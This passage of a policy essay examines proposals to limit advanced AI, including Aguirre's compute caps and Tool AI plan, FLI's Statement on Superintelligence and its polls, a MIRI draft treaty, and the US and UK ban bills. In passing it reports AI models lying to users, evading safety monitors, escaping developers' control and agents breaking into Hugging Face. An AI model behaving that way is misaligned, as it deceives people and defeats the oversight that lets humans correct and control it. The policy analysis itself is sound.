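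Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, then published data on the training of Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* adds that Kaplan now considers training compute an insufficient guide to a model's capabilities.

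These models used less than a tenth of what Aguirre's cap allows. They might qualify for his safe harbor for small systems, because "at least ten times lower" permits a threshold as high as 10²⁶ FLOP. If Anthropic also ran them at under 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, it could have avoided strict liability just by submitting an estimate. This flaw is worse than the high cap, because it would exempt the systems Aguirre designed strict liability for. Regulators could fix it by setting the threshold much lower, or by denying the safe harbor to any system in tier 3.

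In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user added that secret projects would be easier than expected, so a pause could not last as long. A third, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Anthropic was describing most of its models, not all. He guessed that the strongest one then on sale had taken about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that the model whose training Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. If he is right, the delayed model would be the first Claude model that Aguirre's cap would stop.

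The risk from secret projects also depends on how much time they have. A hidden cluster just under 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the speed at which Aguirre's stricter chip controls begin, would need 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years, to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. But if algorithms improve sixfold in a year, the same cluster could then train an equally capable model in a little over six months. Chip controls would delay a secret project, but not by much unless governments kept tightening them.

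Aguirre allows for this, since his international agency could keep lowering the cap, much as Yudkowsky had proposed in 2023. But the practical work of administering thresholds creates pressure to raise them. Kumar and Manning estimate that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators who use compute thresholds will have to cope with large numbers of models or raise the thresholds over time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using thresholds only to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny, alongside other measures. Aguirre's reporting threshold does this, but his cap uses compute alone to decide whether a model is allowed.

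His counting rule is a better defense. Companies increasingly use AI to build the next version of itself, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes, and Aguirre would count the compute of any AI system that helped toward the new model's total. Suppose each generation of a model takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and inherits the full total of the generation before. The twelfth generation would then pass 10²⁷ FLOP, even though no single training run came close. The cap would tighten automatically as humans did less of the work, which is when recursive self-improvement becomes most dangerous. However, a company could reset the count by having an engineer make a "significant change", and a standards body would have to decide what counts as one.

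The most convincing reply is that liability and licensing don't rest on compute alone. Kaplan also wants to judge finished models by what they can do, whether they can evade safety monitors, and how much they speed up AI research. He was answering Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had instead proposed limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Faisal reports that GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have blocked the weaker model first.

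This is much closer to Aguirre's tiers than to his caps, and he wrote that governments might eventually have to regulate by capability or risk. But it loses the main advantage of compute, which is that a chip can count it. Whether a model is strongly autonomous is a matter of judgment, so American and Chinese officials would have to trust each other's assessments or let foreign inspectors test their best models.

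### What Tool AI would offer, and what it would cost

Like Tegmark, Aguirre wants companies to stop at Tool AI, by which he means controllable AI without the full combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *Engineering the future*, the next chapter of his essay, he argues that people would lose surprisingly little by stopping there. Narrow systems already beat humans at many scientific tasks, and physicists and medical researchers could do far more with better tools. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's size could support 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" even if nobody built larger ones.

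Developers could also combine several limited systems into a more powerful one, with people able to follow what passes between them. Where a system acts by itself, Aguirre wants a guarantee, meaning a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Mathematical proof might provide this, for example by showing that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs. Aguirre hopes AI will help them do the same for much larger programs, but he calls the idea very ambitious.

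Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would take longer, and calls this "a real cost". He argues that if humanity waits until AGI is safe, almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits, whereas a mistake made in a rush could be permanent. That is persuasive if the wait is short. Over several decades, a great many people would die of diseases that AGI might have cured, so it would no longer be true that almost everyone benefits.

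Tool AI would bring its own problems, and Aguirre is unsure whether people can manage it. Criminals could use it to design chemical weapons, so he wants strict limits on releasing powerful models for anyone to modify. He also expects large job losses, but fewer than with AGI. He cites economic modeling in which wages rise as machines take over parts of people's jobs and then collapse once machines can do nearly all of the work. Stopping at tools is supposed to keep the wage gains and avoid the collapse.

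He proposes an "Apollo project" for national security instead of a Manhattan Project for AGI. The US government would pay for secure AI chips, proofs that off-switches work, software without exploitable flaws, and scientific research using AI. He thinks a Manhattan Project would hardly speed up American companies, which already spend as much as they can, but would provoke China into starting its own. The Apollo project is the part of his plan that the United States could most easily adopt alone, since secure software and reliable AI are useful whether or not anyone else stops pursuing AGI.

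The hardest part of the plan may be keeping Tool AI from becoming autonomous. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that a very general and capable system may be easy to turn into an autonomous one. His own forecasts support this, since he put the chance that AI would reach human-level agency just by combining existing techniques at 90%. He suggests training models that are bad at planning ahead, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Either would be less useful to a customer who wants a job done, and AI companies were already turning to autonomous agents when he wrote.

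## What does the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence demand, and who supports it?

On October 22, 2025, seven months after Aguirre published his plan, the Future of Life Institute asked the public to support a much simpler demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

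Apart from a short preamble, that is the whole Statement. FLI did not specify who should impose the prohibition, how to enforce it, or who would decide when the conditions hold. FLI also left out AGI, which Aguirre's plan would restrict too, so someone who wants AI to match the best human experts but not surpass them could sign the Statement.

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the Statement, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). His description covers the first condition, safety, but not the second, because a company that had proved its superintelligence safe would still have to wait for the public to agree. Safety is also a matter of degree. Another signer, writing in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence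 For Now* (2025), wanted the risk of everyone dying to be very low, though "not zero", before anyone builds superintelligence.

### Who signed it

The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoğlu, an economist, and Frank Wilczek, a physicist. Signers from politics included Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The evangelical leaders Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore signed, as did Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. Prince Harry and Meghan, the actor Stephen Fry, and the singer Kate Bush also signed.

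Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, but the heads of the leading US labs did not. The signatories FLI highlights include seven former members of Congress but no current ones, and do not include Musk, who signed the 2023 letter.

The Statement had over 800 signers at launch, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted more than 15,000 later that day and almost 65,000 by the end of the month. By June 2026, FLI's list of open letters showed 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter had. The Statement's website has shown only 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. That figure is probably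 old, since it is close to the October 2025 total.

The range of signers is more impressive than the number. Bannon and Rice agree on very little, so their signatures are good evidence that the demand is not partisan. But the signers could still disagree about any law that would put this one-sentence demand into practice.

### What the polls found

FLI released a national US poll with the Statement. Hardin reports that only 5% of respondents supported the status quo of unregulated development, while 73% wanted robust regulation. Sixty-four percent opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark summed up the results by saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that doesn't follow, because someone can reject unregulated development and still want the United States to develop superintelligence first, or have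 no opinion about racing.

In February 2026, FLI surveyed 1,004 likely US voters online about the Statement's demand. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. Another 9% disagreed, and the remaining 22% did neither. The result does not show that support had grown from the earlier poll's 64%, because that poll used different wording and was not limited to likely voters.

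FLI gives a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points for its survey of 1,004 people. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 3.1 points. FLI's margin is larger, about what a random sample of 435 people would have, because FLI had to weight some answers much more heavily than others to match the electorate. Even so, a 60-point lead is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

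The wording is a bigger problem. Few people would object to waiting until scientists agree that something is safe, and the question left out possible drawbacks, such as slower medical research or China taking the lead. In another question, voters chose between two visions of AI. One included human control, protection for children, strong privacy rights and accountable companies, and the other offered fast progress with few rules. Unsurprisingly, 80% chose the first, as did 73% of Trump voters. FLI sponsored both polls while campaigning for the policy they tested. The polls show that many Americans like the idea of a conditional ban, but not whether they would still support one after hearing the case against it.

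### How could anyone enforce a ban?

When the Statement came out, the AI policy writer Dean Ball objected that a moratorium would be difficult to carry out and that FLI had given no details of how to do it. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. The Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement on extinction risk, reported the exchange. Alexander's reply is a reasonable defense of FLI's tactics, but an enforceable law has to forbid an earlier step that officials can detect. Nobody can test whether a system outperforms all humans on essentially all tasks until the system exists, and by then a ban on developing it has failed.

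In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe what the Statement's prohibition could look like in practice. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The threshold for the ban is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model, so the treaty would let people keep using R1 but ban training another model on that scale.

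The coalition would also prohibit research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they expect better algorithms to weaken their compute limit, just as they would weaken Aguirre's cap. They estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so after about four years a developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP could match what had taken 10²⁶ at the start. Eventually a home computer might be enough. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

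Governments would have to find existing AI chips as well as track new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, coalition members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power this would give them to centralize chips and track researchers, but argue that the current path is worse because an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. They propose shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close and its owners could control it. To a reader who doubts either, the plan would mean accepting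 intrusive monitoring, possibly for decades, to prevent something that might not happen.

The Statement's first condition, scientific consensus, might also be impossible to satisfy. Researchers learn about dangerous AI partly by studying capable models, as Amodei argued against the 2023 pause, so a ban could prevent the experiments needed to establish a consensus. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of success over many years and agree on which methods work. A single, globally monitored project would then proceed cautiously, which would allow some learning by building. But they also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so advanced that humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, scientists would have to agree on a prediction about systems they had never tested, and work on weaker models could not fully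 confirm it.

The treaty may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote that once AI can substantially automate AI research, governments must control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. By September 2026, Amodei was describing AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. Governments that adopted the treaty now would probably need to monitor ordinary use of the best models, which Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

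### The American bill

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill that would go further than the Statement by banning superintelligence permanently. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. This definition would cover AGI and perhaps some models already on sale.

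They released the full bill on September 23 with a narrower definition. A system now has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The ban also applies to any system that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. But a system could beat the average person at most tasks long before it could beat every expert, so a court would have to decide which humans to compare it with.

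The bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The bill's effect would depend largely on the president, whose appointees to lead the department could end the pause quickly by writing weak rules or prolong it by writing none.

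Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. This is a sensible attempt to stop development before it is too late. But Scher and colleagues report that models already lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts, so a strict reading of the ban would cover much of today's AI.

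Several employees of AI companies support the bill. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar but wanted "a more measured approach". Six months earlier, he had endorsed a declaration from FLI's coalition that included the Statement's prohibition.

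### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the UK Parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on September 8, 2026. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg as a first step toward an international agreement.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage the country's security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition targets the danger directly and, because it does not compare AI with human intelligence, avoids arguments about what intelligence is. But a fairly narrow system that was extremely good at hacking might qualify, and officials could not safely test whether a system can defeat the army.

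ControlAI's proposal would therefore also restrict what comes before superintelligence. Companies that supply large amounts of compute would have to record who uses it and report to the government. Developers would have to take precautions against improving an AI system's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction. OpenAI's agents had already shown some hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face. Deliberately working to automate AI research would be a crime punishable by up to life in prison. The offenses would cover only activities in the United Kingdom, so a company could move its research abroad, but ministers would have to seek a worldwide ban.

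| Proposal | What counts as superintelligence | Compute limit | When the ban ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's Statement | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | None | After scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | When the dangers have passed, possibly after decades |
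| Sanders and Casar's bill | AI that beats humans in most domains or tasks, or could disempower humanity | Temporary pause at 10²⁵ and above | Never |
| ControlAI's draft | AI that can seriously damage UK security by defeating or evading the state | None, but large suppliers must report | No end specified |

Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the British government will not back the bill and does not consider it the "right approach", though it is exploring narrower measures for national security. Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support. More than 125 UK lawmakers support ControlAI's campaign, but they may not all support a ban. Sobel describes them as recognizing superintelligence as a security threat and calling for binding regulation.

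There is little evidence that the Statement led to either bill. Sanders knew of it, because a draft of his March 2026 bill to halt the construction of AI data centers quotes the Statement and FLI's 2023 letter (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). He also spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, an FLI project, on September 15. But when he and Casar announced the superintelligence bill, they justified it by citing AI systems that had escaped their developers' control and safety promises that companies had broken. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) does not mention the Statement.

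### What FLI asked for in 2026

Critics of the 2023 letter had accused FLI of using speculative dangers to distract people from present harms. The same complaint applies to the Statement, which would do nothing about existing AI. FLI's coalition answered this complaint much better in March 2026 with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The Declaration repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence, but most of it concerns other matters, such as monopolies, privacy, addictive chatbots and harm to children. It demands off-switches for powerful systems and legal liability for developers, and opposes legal personhood for AI.

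The statement's endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Moshe Vardi also endorsed it, although he had disagreed with almost every line of the 2023 letter. A campaign that includes unions and parents' groups can hardly be ignoring present harms, but a campaign with many demands could still bargain away the one about superintelligence while negotiating over easier ones.

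The Declaration also changes one word in the Statement's condition for lifting the prohibition, requiring scientists to agree that superintelligence "can" be built safely rather than that it "will" be. The Declaration's condition is easier to meet, because scientists might agree that a careful team could build superintelligence safely without trusting the companies racing to build it. FLI's February poll also used "can".

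In September 2026, FLI asked governments for measures closer to Aguirre's own plan. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) called on every country to require companies to get a license before developing or releasing AI systems, and to bar companies from its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. He also called on countries to make companies liable for harm and executives criminally liable for significant harm, and to halt the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement. Four days later, in *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) added that governments should invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China, and must not shield companies from liability.

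Neither man explicitly repeated the call to prohibit superintelligence. But if AI systems doing AI research are the fastest route to superintelligence, stopping that research would achieve much of what a prohibition would. Officials could look for such research inside a company today, though they would still have to distinguish an engineer using an AI tool from an AI system running the research.

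### The United Nations and Congress

FLI made these demands during and just after the opening week of the UN General Assembly. On September 21, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", and Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries that declared people must keep control of AI. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". On September 23, the day Sanders and Casar released their bill, Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Brakel reports that Amodei and Altman also proposed on-site inspectors, and that heads of state called for an international institution to govern AI.

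These proposals would slow AI development or increase supervision of it, but they would not prohibit superintelligence, as the Statement demands. President Trump rejected even international governance, telling the General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States would keep its lead over China, Roll Call reports. Tegmark has argued against this belief since 2024, and it makes a treaty led by the United States very unlikely while Trump is president.

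Sanders and Casar's bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January 2027, so the bill could at least get a serious hearing if its sponsors reintroduce it then. Trump could still veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. Several prominent Democrats have also asked for less than a ban. Representative Ro Khanna wants an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California has ordered faster work on a state law for independent oversight of AI companies.
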